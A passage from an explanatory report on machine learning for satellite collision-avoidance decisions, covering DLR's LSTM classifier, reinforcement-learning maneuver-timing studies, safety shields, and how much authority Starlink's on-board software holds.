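3. passes the observations to an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that corrects an estimated orbit with each new measurement;
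4. issues a CDM after each correction, every seven hours on average.

This produces nine messages per event. The models receive none after the fifth, which arrives about 1.5 days before TCA, and the LSTM receives only the third to fifth. The researchers chose three messages because their hand-written programs that imitated the analysts had needed no more.

The network takes ten numbers from each message: the miss distance; its radial, along-track and normal components; the time left to TCA; the Pc; the maximum Pc; the other object's radial and along-track uncertainties; and K, the factor by which the combined covariance would have to be scaled to reach the maximum Pc. A K below 1 marks a diluted event. The researchers raised any Pc below 1 in a million to that value. The network has 100 memory units, which gives it about 44,500 adjustable weights, and it outputs a single score between 0 and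 1.

The 50 m limit is much larger than most satellites. In the rocket fragment example, the combined radius is 10 m, so if passes were spread evenly over a disk 50 m in radius, only (10/50)², or 4%, of these "collisions" would involve contact. Labeling the rest "go" is reasonable, because no analyst can tell a 10 m pass from a 40 m pass a day and a half ahead. But the model's recall is the share of close passes it finds, and its recall for actual impacts could be higher or lower.

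### The model against six sets of rules

For comparison, Ravi and colleagues used their six sets of rules. Each set was based on one analyst's explanations in the survey and adjusted to reproduce all 30 of that analyst's decisions. Analyst 6's set has only one rule, which gives "go" if the Pc exceeded 1 in 1,000 in any of the last three messages. Analyst 2's set gives "go" for any predicted miss below 150 m, and for some larger misses if the Pc is high or has risen sharply.

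All seven programs then judged the same 1,600 simulated events. The paper's main score is F1, which combines precision p and recall q:

F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A program with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. The LSTM's F1 is 2 × 0.84 × 0.93 / (0.84 + 0.93) ≈ 0.88.

The last column of the table, the share of misses for which a program ordered a maneuver, can be calculated from the other figures. The test set contained 800 collisions and 800 misses. With a recall of 0.93, the LSTM caught 744 of the collisions. Those were 84% of its "go" decisions (its precision), so it must have chosen "go" about 886 times. The other 142 were false alarms, about 18% of the 800 misses.

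| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 18% |
| Rules for Analyst 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 10% |
| Rules for Analyst 2 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 14% |
| Rules for Analyst 3 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 7% |
| Rules for Analyst 4 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 7% |
| Rules for Analyst 5 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 6% |
| Rules for Analyst 6 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 6% |
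| Always "go" (not in the paper) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 100% |

A program that always chose "go" would have a higher F1 than any of the six rule sets. When half of all events are collisions, F1 favors programs that maneuver often, and the rule sets maneuver sparingly. The gap between 0.88 and 0.62 therefore reflects both how well each program distinguishes collisions from other events and how often it maneuvers.

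One can separate them by letting the rules for Analyst 2 order extra maneuvers at random until their false-alarm rate also reaches 18%. Their recall would then rise from 51% to about 53%, still far below the LSTM's 93%. So on these events the LSTM really does separate close passes from misses much better than the rules do. It also scored almost the same on its training events as on the test events, so it did not simply memorize them. (The researchers chose the network's settings by trying combinations on all 8,000 events, which may flatter the result slightly.)

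Ravi and colleagues found that even their best rule set missed 49% of the simulated collisions. This is evidence against their suggestion that the rule sets could still serve as a first filter to remove events unlikely to become critical, because a filter has to be good at keeping dangerous events.

### Why the model barely used Pc

To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how far the F1 score fell. It fell most when they replaced the radial separation, and the normal separation also mattered a great deal. The model did almost as well as before when they replaced the collision probability.

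The label explains much of this, because the model had to predict whether a distance would be below 50 m, and predicted distances are direct evidence about that. The radial and normal parts are especially useful because they are usually less uncertain than the along-track part. If the fragment will almost certainly pass 300 m above the satellite, it will almost certainly not come within 50 m, however uncertain its position along the track. Pc is a less direct measure of this distance, since it depends on the objects' size and can be low merely because of dilution. The simulated data include misses with a high Pc and collisions with a low one.

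NASA's experiments used different labels and found the opposite pattern. Mashiku and colleagues trained support-vector machines on one quantity at a time to sort encounters into safe and unsafe. The labels came from Monte Carlo simulation, which runs an encounter many times with random errors. The model trained on Pc alone matched 99.95% of the labels, and the one trained on miss distance alone matched 83%. A feature's importance in such a test thus depends heavily on how the researchers chose the labels.

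The researchers also removed only one feature at a time, so when they blanked out the Pc, the network could recover much of the same information from its other inputs. The Pc is calculated from the miss distance and the covariances, most of which the LSTM also receives, along with the maximum Pc and K. Blanking out the Pc, the maximum Pc and K together would have been a better test of whether the model needed them.

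Ravi and colleagues call the model's reliance on distance "particularly promising" because the model focused on what determines the answer. This is good evidence that the training worked, but it is less reassuring about using the model in service, because the label is not what an operator cares about. An operator also needs a reason for each decision, and the blanking test gives only an average over many events. Anyone can see why Analyst 6's rule led to a maneuver, but the LSTM gives only a score.

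### The model on events that people judged

The researchers also ran the LSTM on the 30 events from the survey. Its precision and recall against each analyst imply that it chose "go" for eight events. The table compares its agreement with the analysts to that of a program that never chooses to maneuver.

| Analyst | Agreement with the LSTM | Agreement with "never go" | LSTM's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
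| 1 | 50% | 43% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 53% | 53% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 70% | 83% | 0.31 |
| 6 | 77% | 97% | 0.22 |

On average, the LSTM agreed with the analysts 65% of the time, slightly less than the 68% agreement that never maneuvering would have achieved. The F1 score treats the analyst's go decisions as correct. The highest F1 was 0.53, with Analyst 4, based on five shared go decisions. Choosing eight events at random would have produced about three. The F1 against the combined judgment of Analysts 1 to 5 was 0.43.

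These scores are low compared with 0.88, but the LSTM's disagreement with the analysts is within the range of their disagreement with one another. On the same measure, Analysts 4 and 5 score 0.63 against each other, Analysts 3 and 4 score 0.24, and Analysts 1 and 6 score zero because they had no go decision in common.

Ravi and colleagues conclude that the LSTM makes "very different decisions" from the analysts, and they attribute this to its training data and its different criteria. The 30 events look unlike the simulated ones. The rules for Analysts 4 and 5 refer to along-track uncertainties above 10 km and 18 km, and a simulator with 25 accurate radars and almost no unpredictable forces would probably seldom produce uncertainties that large. A network can behave erratically on inputs far outside its training data. The 30 events have no known outcome, so the LSTM may also have been right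 where it differed from the analysts.

### Does the model decide better than operators?

Ravi and colleagues say that the LSTM outperforms the rule sets and is a promising way to automate or supplement the decision. They do not claim that it decides better than the analysts. Someone could argue that it must, because the rule sets reproduce the analysts' decisions perfectly and the LSTM beats every rule set by a wide margin on events with known answers. If that argument were sound, an operator could cite it as grounds for replacing its analysts.

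The study's weakest premise is that its rules decide as the analysts would. No analyst judged any of the 8,000 simulated events. The researchers fitted each rule set to 30 decisions and describe the sets as "essentially overfitted", meaning that they match those decisions but may not capture how the analyst thinks. Analyst 6 ordered only one maneuver, so many different rules would have matched all 30 of that analyst's decisions.

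The rule chosen for Analyst 6 leaves out one of that analyst's two reasons to maneuver, a miss distance below 100 m. The omission made no difference on the 30 survey events. It could make a large difference on the simulated events, because half of them are passes within 50 m and many of those presumably also had a predicted miss distance below 100 m. The real Analyst 6 would have caught at least some collisions that the rule missed.

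One of the rules for Analyst 1 could cause a similar distortion. It gives "no-go" whenever the last message arrives more than 1.7 days before TCA. A person following that rule would be waiting for better data. This test has no later message, so a simulated collision whose last usable message came before that cutoff would count as a miss by the analyst.

The LSTM and the rules were also developed from unequal data. The LSTM trained on 6,400 events, each with the right answer, from the same simulator that produced the test events. The rules came from 30 adapted ESA events without right answers. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge this difference and expect that rules based on thousands of decisions would do better. The paper does not compare the LSTM with a simple rule whose limits on radial and normal separation were tuned on the same 6,400 events, which would be a useful test. If such a rule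 reached an F1 of, say, 0.85, most of the LSTM's lead would come from training on the simulator's events, and an operator might prefer the rule because people can read it.

The label favors a program that predicts distance. Of the six rule sets, the one for Analyst 2, who ranked miss distance first, did best, which the researchers say is not surprising. Analysts decide whether the risk justifies a maneuver, not which objects will pass within 50 m, and nearly every alarm they see in practice ends harmlessly. In the simulation, half of the alarms end in what the test counts as a collision. An analyst who knew this would maneuver far more often than usual, but the rules did not account for it, so the test penalizes them for choices that make sense in real operations.

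DLR's simulated messages, like Kessler's, are cleaner than real ones because they leave out the effects of badly calibrated radars and solar storms. A later DLR thesis, Cozzolino's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Risk Assessment and Maneuver Decision-Making for Satellite Conjunctions* (2025), begins to examine how much message errors matter. Cozzolino generated encounters with exactly known geometry and then added errors to the messages. He trained and tested five neural networks on five data sets, each with a different error, and describes the results as promising. Operators would learn the most from seeing how a network trained on one kind of error handles another, because nobody knows in advance how wrong next year's messages will be.

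The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a network can learn to predict a day and a half ahead which simulated encounters will end in a close pass, and can do so far better than rules written for other events. It is still unknown whether the network would outperform the people who wrote those rules.

### What the scores mean when collisions are rare

Precision depends on how common collisions are. In the test, half of the events were collisions, and 84% of the LSTM's go decisions were correct. If passes were instead spread evenly over a disk 500 m in radius, only (50/500)², or 1%, would come within 50 m. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 5% of the LSTM's go decisions would then be for passes that close.

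Actual collisions are much rarer again. Take 10,000 events at the usual threshold, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision. Assume that the simulated error rates carry over to real collisions and real misses, and that a maneuver removes the whole risk. On average, there is one collision to prevent:

- Collisions averted: 1 × 0.93 = 0.93
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.177 ≈ 1,771
- All maneuvers: 0.93 + 1,771 ≈ 1,772
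- Maneuvers per collision averted: 1,772 / 0.93 ≈ 1,900

The model's precision is 84%, but only about one "go" in 1,900 would avert a collision, and 7% of collisions would still happen. These figures should be compared with the alternatives. An operator who moves for every event at this level makes 10,000 maneuvers per collision averted. The next table gives each policy's total loss, measured in maneuvers, under two views of how bad a collision is.

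| Policy for 10,000 events | Maneuvers | Expected collisions | Cost if a collision equals 1,000 maneuvers | Cost if it equals 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Always move | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| LSTM | 1,772 | 0.07 | 1,842 | 2,472 |
| Rules for Analyst 2 | 1,356 | 0.49 | 1,846 | 6,256 |
| Rules for Analyst 5 | 568 | 0.62 | 1,188 | 6,768 |

If a collision is only as bad as 1,000 maneuvers, never moving gives the lowest combined loss from collisions and maneuvers. At 10,000, the LSTM's loss is a quarter of that from either never moving or always moving, and less than half of that from the rules. The LSTM does better than both never moving and always moving when a collision is as bad as roughly 1,900 to 118,000 maneuvers. Above that range, the 7% of collisions it misses outweigh all the maneuvers it saves, and the operator should move every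 time.

An operator can also adjust how readily the model chooses "go". If its score s is accurate for the balanced training data, so that 80% of events with a score of 0.8 are collisions there, one can convert it to real conditions:

real odds of collision = s/(1 − s) × 1/9,999

A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 9,999, or about a 1 in 2,500 chance of a collision. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the usual cutoff of 0.5 happens to match the usual maneuver threshold. SpaceX's threshold of 3 in 10 million would need a cutoff of about 0.003. Neural networks' scores are often inaccurate near 0 or 1, so an operator would have to check them on many simulated misses and collisions before trusting a cutoff that low.

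All of this assumes that the error rates would be the same for real encounters, though they could be higher or lower. Most real objects that trigger a warning pass much farther away than 500 m, and the model might rule those out more easily than the simulated misses. Actual impacts are also farther from the 50 m dividing line than many of the simulated collisions, which could raise recall. But a solar storm or a badly estimated covariance could make a real collision look like a clear miss.

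A more basic objection is that, once an operator has sorted events by an accurate Pc, the LSTM cannot help choose among those with the same Pc. Suppose the Pc is exactly right given everything in the messages, and every event has a Pc of 1 in 10,000. The LSTM uses the same messages, so it has no further information about which events will end in a collision. Collisions would be as common among its no-go decisions as among its go decisions. If it moved the satellite for 18% of the events, it would prevent 18% of the collisions, the same share as if an operator had picked 18% of the events at random.

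The model can separate the simulated events so well partly because half of them are collisions by design, and the Pc formula does not account for this. In real operations, the model could improve on Pc only where the reported value is wrong or omits information from earlier messages. Real messages contain such errors, and Mashiku and colleagues make more realistic covariances a key recommendation because unrealistic ones undermine every method of assessing risk. To learn to find these errors, a model would need training data that include them and record the true outcome of each encounter.

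## Models that weigh fuel, timing and risk

DLR's LSTM produces a single answer, a day and a half before the encounter. An operator who gets an earlier warning must decide whether to act now or wait for better data. Operators who wait often find that no maneuver is needed, but if one is, it uses more fuel. Several groups have built software that makes this choice, which requires measuring fuel use and collision risk on a common scale.

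### What waiting is worth

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). For the rocket fragment, its parts could be:

- the state, which is what the software knows now, such as the Pc and the time left;
- the actions, wait or maneuver;
- the transition probabilities, which say how likely each next state is, given the current state and action;
- the costs, which are fuel for a maneuver and a penalty for collision risk;
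- the horizon, which is the number of decisions left before TCA.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the event got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy follows from

V(s, t) = minimum over a of [cost(s, a) + average of V(s′, t + 1)]

Here V is the lowest expected cost from state s at step t onward, a is an action and s′ is the next state. The calculation starts at the last decision and works backward.

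Suppose the fragment's Pc is 3 in 10,000 two days before TCA. A maneuver removes the whole risk and carries a penalty of 1 today or 2 tomorrow. A collision carries a penalty of 10,000. If the operator waits, a radar will observe the fragment overnight. The observation has a 30% chance of raising the Pc to 10 in 10,000 and a 70% chance of lowering it to 1 in a million.

- If the Pc rises, moving tomorrow costs 2 and staying costs 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, so the satellite should move.
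- If it falls, moving costs 2 and staying costs 0.01, so the satellite should stay.
- Waiting therefore costs 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.01 ≈ 0.61 on average, compared with 1 for moving today and 3 for never moving.

The operator should wait. But suppose the radar has only a 50% chance of observing the fragment. Without new tracking, the Pc stays at 3 in 10,000, and moving tomorrow (an expected loss of 2) is better than staying (3). The expected loss from waiting is then 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 2 ≈ 1.30, more than for moving today, so the satellite should move today. Waiting is valuable only if useful data will probably arrive, and about half of ESA's messages contain no new tracking of the other object.

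Real problems have far too many states to solve by hand, and nobody knows the exact probabilities of moving from one state to another. In reinforcement learning, software tries a policy on many simulated encounters and adjusts it so that choices followed by low penalties become more likely.

### Acting early saves fuel but adds maneuvers

Kuhl, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance*, solved a similar problem by tree search instead of training. Before each decision, their program simulates up to 200 ways the event could unfold and picks the action with the lower average penalty. A new message arrives every eight hours, starting 72 hours before TCA. The goal is a final Pc below 1 in 100,000.

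The researchers compared the search with nine fixed rules on 90,000 simulated encounters. Under each rule, the satellite stays on course until a cutoff time, then maneuvers as soon as the collision probability (Pc) is above the limit. An encounter is "safe" if the Pc would fall below the limit without a maneuver, and "unsafe" otherwise.

| Method | Average speed change, safe encounters | Average speed change, unsafe encounters | Unsafe encounters resolved |
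|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that acts from 72 hours | 11.1 | 11.7 | 100% |
| Rule that acts from 48 hours | 12.1 | 14.3 | 99.8% |
| Rule that acts from 8 hours | 18.4 | 36.6 | 93.9% |
| Tree search up to TCA | 11.0 | 11.8 | 99.9% |
| Tree search up to the last message | 10.4 | 15.5 | 98.2% |

(Speed changes are in thousandths of the paper's unit.)

The rule that acts on the first warning used less fuel than any other fixed rule, even in safe encounters. The best search used 6% less than that rule in safe encounters but left more of the unsafe ones above the limit. By these figures, the 72-hour rule is cheapest if fewer than about 39% of encounters are safe, and the search up to the last message is cheapest if more than about 87% are. (The paper's text names the other search for the upper range, which does not match its own table.)

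Waiting does badly here partly because it gives the software little new information. In the simulator, uncertainty about the debris's position falls by only about 30% on average over eight updates. In the invented rocket fragment event, it falls by a factor of eight in the last two days. Kuhl and colleagues say their conclusion about waiting is specific to the simulation.

NASA's real events suggest a similar trade-off, though. Hejduk and colleagues counted how many had a Pc above 1 in 10,000 at each point. If the fuel for a maneuver is inversely proportional to the time left, the totals would be:

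| Decision point | Maneuvers | Fuel for each | Total fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before TCA | 59 | 0.33 | 20 |
| Two days | 48 | 0.5 | 24 |
| One day | 33 | 1 | 33 |

Acting early saves fuel but nearly doubles the number of maneuvers, so a satellite short of fuel should tend to move early, while one that loses valuable observations with every maneuver should tend to wait. The table makes early action look somewhat better than it is, because some events cross the threshold only later and would need a late maneuver anyway.

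### A policy based on ESA's messages

*A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, by Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, relies more on real data. The model's state contains the miss distance, the debris's along-track uncertainty and whether the satellite has already maneuvered. At each of up to 21 steps, the software can delay the decision or maneuver the satellite.

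The researchers used 161,124 of ESA's public messages, from 11,155 events, to build a simulator for training the policy. At each step, the simulator multiplies the miss distance and the uncertainty by separate random factors, whose distributions match the changes in ESA's data. The researchers also tested the trained policy on historical events.

To avoid a possible collision, the satellite raises its orbit slightly, so that each lap takes longer and it reaches the crossing point late. At 7.5 km per second, a delay of 0.27 seconds puts it 2 km behind where it would have been. If it maneuvers one day ahead, or about 15 laps, each lap has to take 0.018 seconds longer. Maneuvering three days ahead cuts this to 0.006 seconds, which takes about a third of the fuel.

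The software minimizes

η × fuel cost + (1 − η) × risk cost

The risk cost is 1 if the final collision probability (Pc) is above the threshold and −1 otherwise. The weight η is 0.25 by default. A small neural network gives the probability of maneuvering in each state. Training normally runs for 4,000 batches of 200 encounters. After each batch, the training program adjusts the network to favor the choices that led to lower costs. Early in training, it also picks 10% of actions at random, so that training includes choices the network would not have made.

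Ferrara and colleagues compared the trained policy with a fixed one that waits until 24 hours before TCA and then decides. Dividing total fuel by fuel per maneuver gives the approximate number of maneuvers, which the fuel tables leave out:

| Encounters | Policy | Total fuel | Fuel per maneuver | Maneuvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Trained | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g | about 320 |
| Simulated | 24-hour cutoff | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g | about 230 |
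| Historical | Trained | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g | about 230 |
| Historical | 24-hour cutoff | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g | about 130 |

The trained policy used about a third less fuel on simulated encounters but about a sixth more on historical ones. The paper emphasizes that fuel per maneuver fell in both cases, but on the historical encounters the policy made so many more maneuvers that an operator would still have used more fuel overall.

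The risk results are also mixed. Both policies made more than 80% of their maneuvers in events that were truly high-risk, but the cutoff policy had fewer false alarms. When the researchers varied η, the trained policy maneuvered less often than the cutoff policy in high-risk events and more often in low-risk ones. This seems inconsistent with the abstract's claim that the trained policy's collision-risk guarantees are equal or better.

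The simulator also doesn't link changes in the predicted miss distance to uncertainty about the debris's position, although that link affects the value of waiting. At a given step, a predicted miss of 100 m tends to change by the same percentage whether the position is known to within 50 m or 5 km. In reality, a new radar pass could move the less certain prediction by kilometers.

No analyst judged these encounters, and the 24-hour cutoff is a poor substitute for one, since NASA's teams usually decide a day earlier.

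### Three policies trained in simulators

An MDP assumes that the software has access to the true state. In a partially observable MDP, the software receives only noisy or incomplete observations and must infer the state from the observations so far. *Spacecraft Autonomous Decision-Planning for Collision Avoidance* (Bourriez, Loizeau and Abdin, 2023) uses a partially observable MDP. Its simulator generates debris on collision courses with a satellite. An LSTM network receives noisy positions and velocities for both and chooses among 625 thrust commands.

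The paper names a simple threshold rule as its baseline but gives no collision rates or fuel totals for either method. Its evidence is that training error fell and average reward rose over up to 200 simulated environments. This shows that the network learned something about the simulator, but not that it made better decisions than the threshold rule, let alone a human operator.

*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Orbital Collision Avoidance in Partially Observable Environments* (Georges and Abdin, 2026) tests how much memory helps by comparing a transformer, which can draw on past observations, with a network that uses only the latest one. In the paper's simulator, observations become noisier and drop out more often as the debris gets farther away. On 384 new encounters at the medium noise level, the transformer's fuel use was 1.38, compared with 1.47 for the other network.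 At the highest noise level, the transformer used slightly more fuel, 1.44 against 1.41. Both networks kept the estimated collision probability below 1 in 10,000 every time.

Every encounter in this test required a maneuver, so it could not show whether either network would leave a satellite alone when no maneuver was needed. The networks also steered satellites 11 to 15 km away from debris that would otherwise have come within 50 m. The training reward probably contributed to these wide margins. In place of Pc, it used exp(−½d²), where d is the miss distance in standard deviations. This is the exponential factor in the standard Pc formula, without the factor that accounts for the objects' small size. It falls below 1 in 10,000 only if the satellite passes at least 4.3 standard deviations away, even when dilution has already made Pc negligible.

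*Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance*, by Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, reports the most striking figures. Its simulator covers geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, and gives the software the exact positions of up to 100 pieces of debris. The researchers ran 1,000 encounters with each method:

| Method | Collisions avoided | Average fuel |
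|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 97.5% | 254 kg |
| Rule based on distance and time | 20.7% | 138 kg |
| Planner that calculates a sideways push | 27.5% | 4 kg |
| No action | 0% | 0 kg |

In five of the trained policy's 975 successes, the satellite ran out of fuel. Luna and colleagues attribute the high fuel use to a reward that overemphasized avoiding collisions. The encounters were also very different from those operators usually handle. A satellite that did nothing collided after about 64 seconds on average, while real operators usually have days to act, and with that much time a few grams of fuel can be enough.

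None of these studies, including the two on timing, compared software with human decisions on the same events. They show that software can beat particular fixed rules in particular simulators, but they don't show that it matches human operators. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers and found that most of the evidence comes from simulation. One exception is a learned controller on the small satellite InnoCube, though it controls only which way the satellite points. It met its pointing target in all seven trials in orbit, compared with three of seven for the ordinary controller.

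### Who sets the price of a collision

In the two-step example, a collision was as bad as 10,000 early maneuvers. Changing only that number changes the best policy:

| A collision is as bad as | Move today | Wait, then move if the Pc rises | Never move | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 maneuvers | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Never move |
| 10,000 maneuvers | 1 | 0.61 | 3.0 | Wait |
| 1 million maneuvers | 1 | 1.3 | 301 | Move today |

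The best choice depends on how many maneuvers the operator considers as bad as one collision. Below about 2,000, the best choice is never to move. Between about 2,000 and 570,000, it is to wait, and above that, it is to move today. Calling a choice "optimal" therefore means little until the operator knows this number.

Operators now set this rate indirectly, through their maneuver thresholds. In these studies, the researchers set it when they wrote the reward, often in a form that an operator would struggle to interpret. Kuhl and colleagues imposed a penalty of 0.5 for ending with a Pc above the limit, about 42 times the typical cost of an early maneuver. The penalty doesn't grow as the final Pc rises further above the limit, so it implies that a collision is as bad as 4.2 million early maneuvers when the final Pc is 1 in 100,000, but only 4,200 when it is 1 in 100.

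In Ferrara and colleagues' objective, the risk cost changes by 2 when the final Pc crosses the threshold, so avoiding a crossing is worth 2(1 − η)/η units of fuel cost. That is 6 units at η = 0.25, 2 at 0.5 and about 0.2 at 0.9. The trained policy's choices stayed fairly stable for η up to 0.5. Above that, it caught fewer high-risk events. It used far less fuel at 0.8 and 0.9, and at 1 it never moved the satellite.

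The operator is the natural party to choose the rate at which a model trades fuel against collision risk, but an operator that counts only its own losses will give collisions too little weight, because they would also harm other operators. The rate should also change as the satellite uses up its fuel, and a policy trained for one rate will not adapt unless the developers make the rate an input or retrain the policy.

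### Rare dangerous choices and hard limits

A policy can do well on average and still make a terrible decision. Suppose it lowers the penalty by 0.4 units in each of 10,000 encounters, or 4,000 units in total, but once fails to maneuver when the collision probability is 1 in 10. If a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 units, that mistake adds an expected penalty of 1,000. The average still improves by 0.3 units per encounter, although a maneuver with a two-unit penalty would have removed a 10% chance of losing the satellite.

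Ordinary testing would probably miss such a mistake. If it occurs once in 10,000 encounters, a test of 1,000 encounters has about a 10% chance of including it. Georges and Abdin found no failures in 384 encounters, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.8%.

One response is to penalize bad outcomes more heavily, but Lu and colleagues point out that a penalty sets no hard limit. A constrained MDP does limit a chosen quantity, such as the share of encounters that end above the threshold. Mu and colleagues have applied this method to debris avoidance, according to *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The limit applies to the average, so a single encounter can still go badly wrong.

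Another measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes. In the example, suppose the worst 1% of encounters would normally carry a penalty of two units each. The single bad decision raises their average penalty from 2 to about 12, but raises the average over all encounters by only 0.1. Training on this measure would discourage the mistake much more strongly, but would not guarantee that the software avoids it.

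A stricter method is a shield, a separate program that checks each action and replaces any that would break a limit. For a satellite, it could trigger a maneuver whenever the Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000 at the last moment to act, whatever the learned policy chose. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an experiment in which training with a safety constraint was only marginally better than ordinary training, which supports using a shield. A shield can also limit the probability of reaching forbidden states, as in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

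A shield limits what the learned policy can decide. With a collision probability limit of 1 in 10,000, the policy would still decide when to move and how to respond to smaller risks. At SpaceX's threshold of 3 in 10 million, the shield would require most of the maneuvers, and the policy would decide little except their timing.

Keeping the calculated Pc below a limit also doesn't guarantee that the true risk is below it. In 6% of the unsafe encounters simulated by Kuhl and colleagues, the Pc was acceptable at the last message, eight hours before TCA, but then rose above the limit. A shield that relied on that message could not have caught these cases. The researchers suggest a lower threshold or a later final decision, both of which would use more fuel. A shield must also step in while the satellite still has enough fuel and time for a safe maneuver.

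## What operators have already handed to software

None of those trained policies has moved a real satellite to avoid a collision. Simpler software has done so for years, and SpaceX's software now moves a satellite about once every 76 seconds. Judging what this implies for learned models requires separating how much authority the software has from where its decision rule came from.

### Five degrees of delegation

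Suppose a program has calculated a Pc of 2.7 in 10,000 for the rocket fragment and found a maneuver that would lower it. The operator can give the program more or less authority from there:

| Degree | What the software does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts alerts | Puts the fragment at the top of the analyst's list | The satellite stays on course |
| Recommends | Proposes a maneuver, which the analyst can change or ignore | The satellite stays on course |
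| Acts after approval | Prepares the commands and sends them once the analyst agrees | The satellite stays on course |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the maneuver and carries it out unless the analyst stops it | The satellite moves |
| Acts alone | Carries out the maneuver and reports it afterward | The satellite moves |

The largest step is from letting software maneuver a satellite only after an analyst approves to letting it do so unless an analyst objects, because the maneuver then goes ahead even if the analyst is asleep or out of contact.

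The table covers only the decision to move a satellite. Even a program that only sorts alerts decides alone not to move the satellite whenever it keeps an event off the analyst's list. At CARA, software does this with every event whose collision probability is too low to send to an analyst.

The software's authority doesn't depend on how it reaches its answer. An operator could give full authority to a rule as simple as "maneuver if Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000." DLR's LSTM is far more complicated but has no authority, because nobody has connected it to a satellite. The kind of rule does affect how predictable the software is. Anyone can work out in advance what a threshold rule will do with a given Pc, but an operator has to test a learned model to find out.

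The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion because in this field it usually means that the calculations run on board the satellite. Staff of NASA, SpaceX and two other companies call that usage incomplete and misleading in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023). They argue that the important question is whether other operators can learn of a planned maneuver in time, and that the computer's location makes no difference if the satellite is in constant contact with the ground.

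### How a Starlink satellite decides to move

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, according to SpaceX's July 2026 report to the US communications regulator. The first generation made 65,137, or about 36 per satellite per year, and the second generation made 142,015, or about 46 per satellite per year. If an analyst had spent half an hour on each maneuver, SpaceX would have needed about 24 analysts on duty at all times.

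The satellites move when the Pc exceeds 3 in 10 million. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance, but it does not give their values. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues describe how the process worked in 2023:

1. The US Space Force screens a deliberately large volume around the satellite's expected path. The resulting CDMs go up to the satellite and serve as a map of its neighborhood, including objects that would matter only if it changed course.
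2. About every ten minutes, the on-board software recalculates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
3. If the satellite is about to leave its assigned box in the constellation, the software plans a small maneuver to keep it there.
4. The software checks the resulting path against the CDMs. If the collision risk is too high, it changes the path and checks again until the risk is acceptable.
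5. The plan for the next 12 hours is locked, and only the collision-avoidance part of the software can still change it.
6. The satellite sends its plan to the ground at the next opportunity, and typically maneuvers within about five hours of settling the plan.

Satellites that are climbing or descending have shorter limits, and their plans lock at three hours. The system allows maneuvers that create a new close approach beyond the 12-hour horizon, even though another maneuver will then be necessary. The total therefore includes some maneuvers that correct for earlier ones.

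Every step is a physical calculation or a comparison with a limit that people set. Neither this paper nor SpaceX's accounts describe a learned component in the decision. SpaceX does not publish its code, so learned parts may exist, such as in the programs that identify objects in camera images, but outsiders cannot count them as evidence.

The data have improved since 2023. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, a web page from January 2026, describes a tracking system that uses nearly 30,000 star trackers, the small cameras that satellites carry to work out which way they are pointing. Together, the cameras detect passing objects about 30 million times a day, and the system produces new CDMs within minutes. SpaceX opened the service to outside operators on August 25, 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026).

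SpaceX illustrates the value of Stargaze with an encounter from late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 m from another company's satellite, whose operator was not sharing its planned path. Five hours before their closest approach, the other satellite maneuvered, and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 m. Stargaze detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned its own maneuver.

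SpaceX says the outcome might have been worse with less frequent observations, slower screening or a need for human approval. The first two claims are convincing, since the military's next screening might have come too late. The claim about approval is more doubtful, because an on-call analyst could have answered within minutes, with hours to spare. The better argument for removing approval is the workload of more than 1,100 maneuvers a day.

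### What SpaceX's staff still do

People at SpaceX choose the threshold that the software applies, and they have changed it. In 2022 it was 1 in 100,000, according to Space Explored's *SpaceX reaffirms importance of space sustainability for Starlink and other satellites* (2022). The present value is about 33 times lower. SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S* proposes a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for the company's planned orbital data centers, a system of up to a million satellites. Maneuvers would bring the risk down to 1 in a million or less.

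Staff also deal with other operators. SpaceX's *Satellite Operators* page lists a phone number and an email address that reach the collision-avoidance team at any hour. The company coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months its report covers, so it made the great majority of the 207,152 maneuvers without coordinating with another operator.

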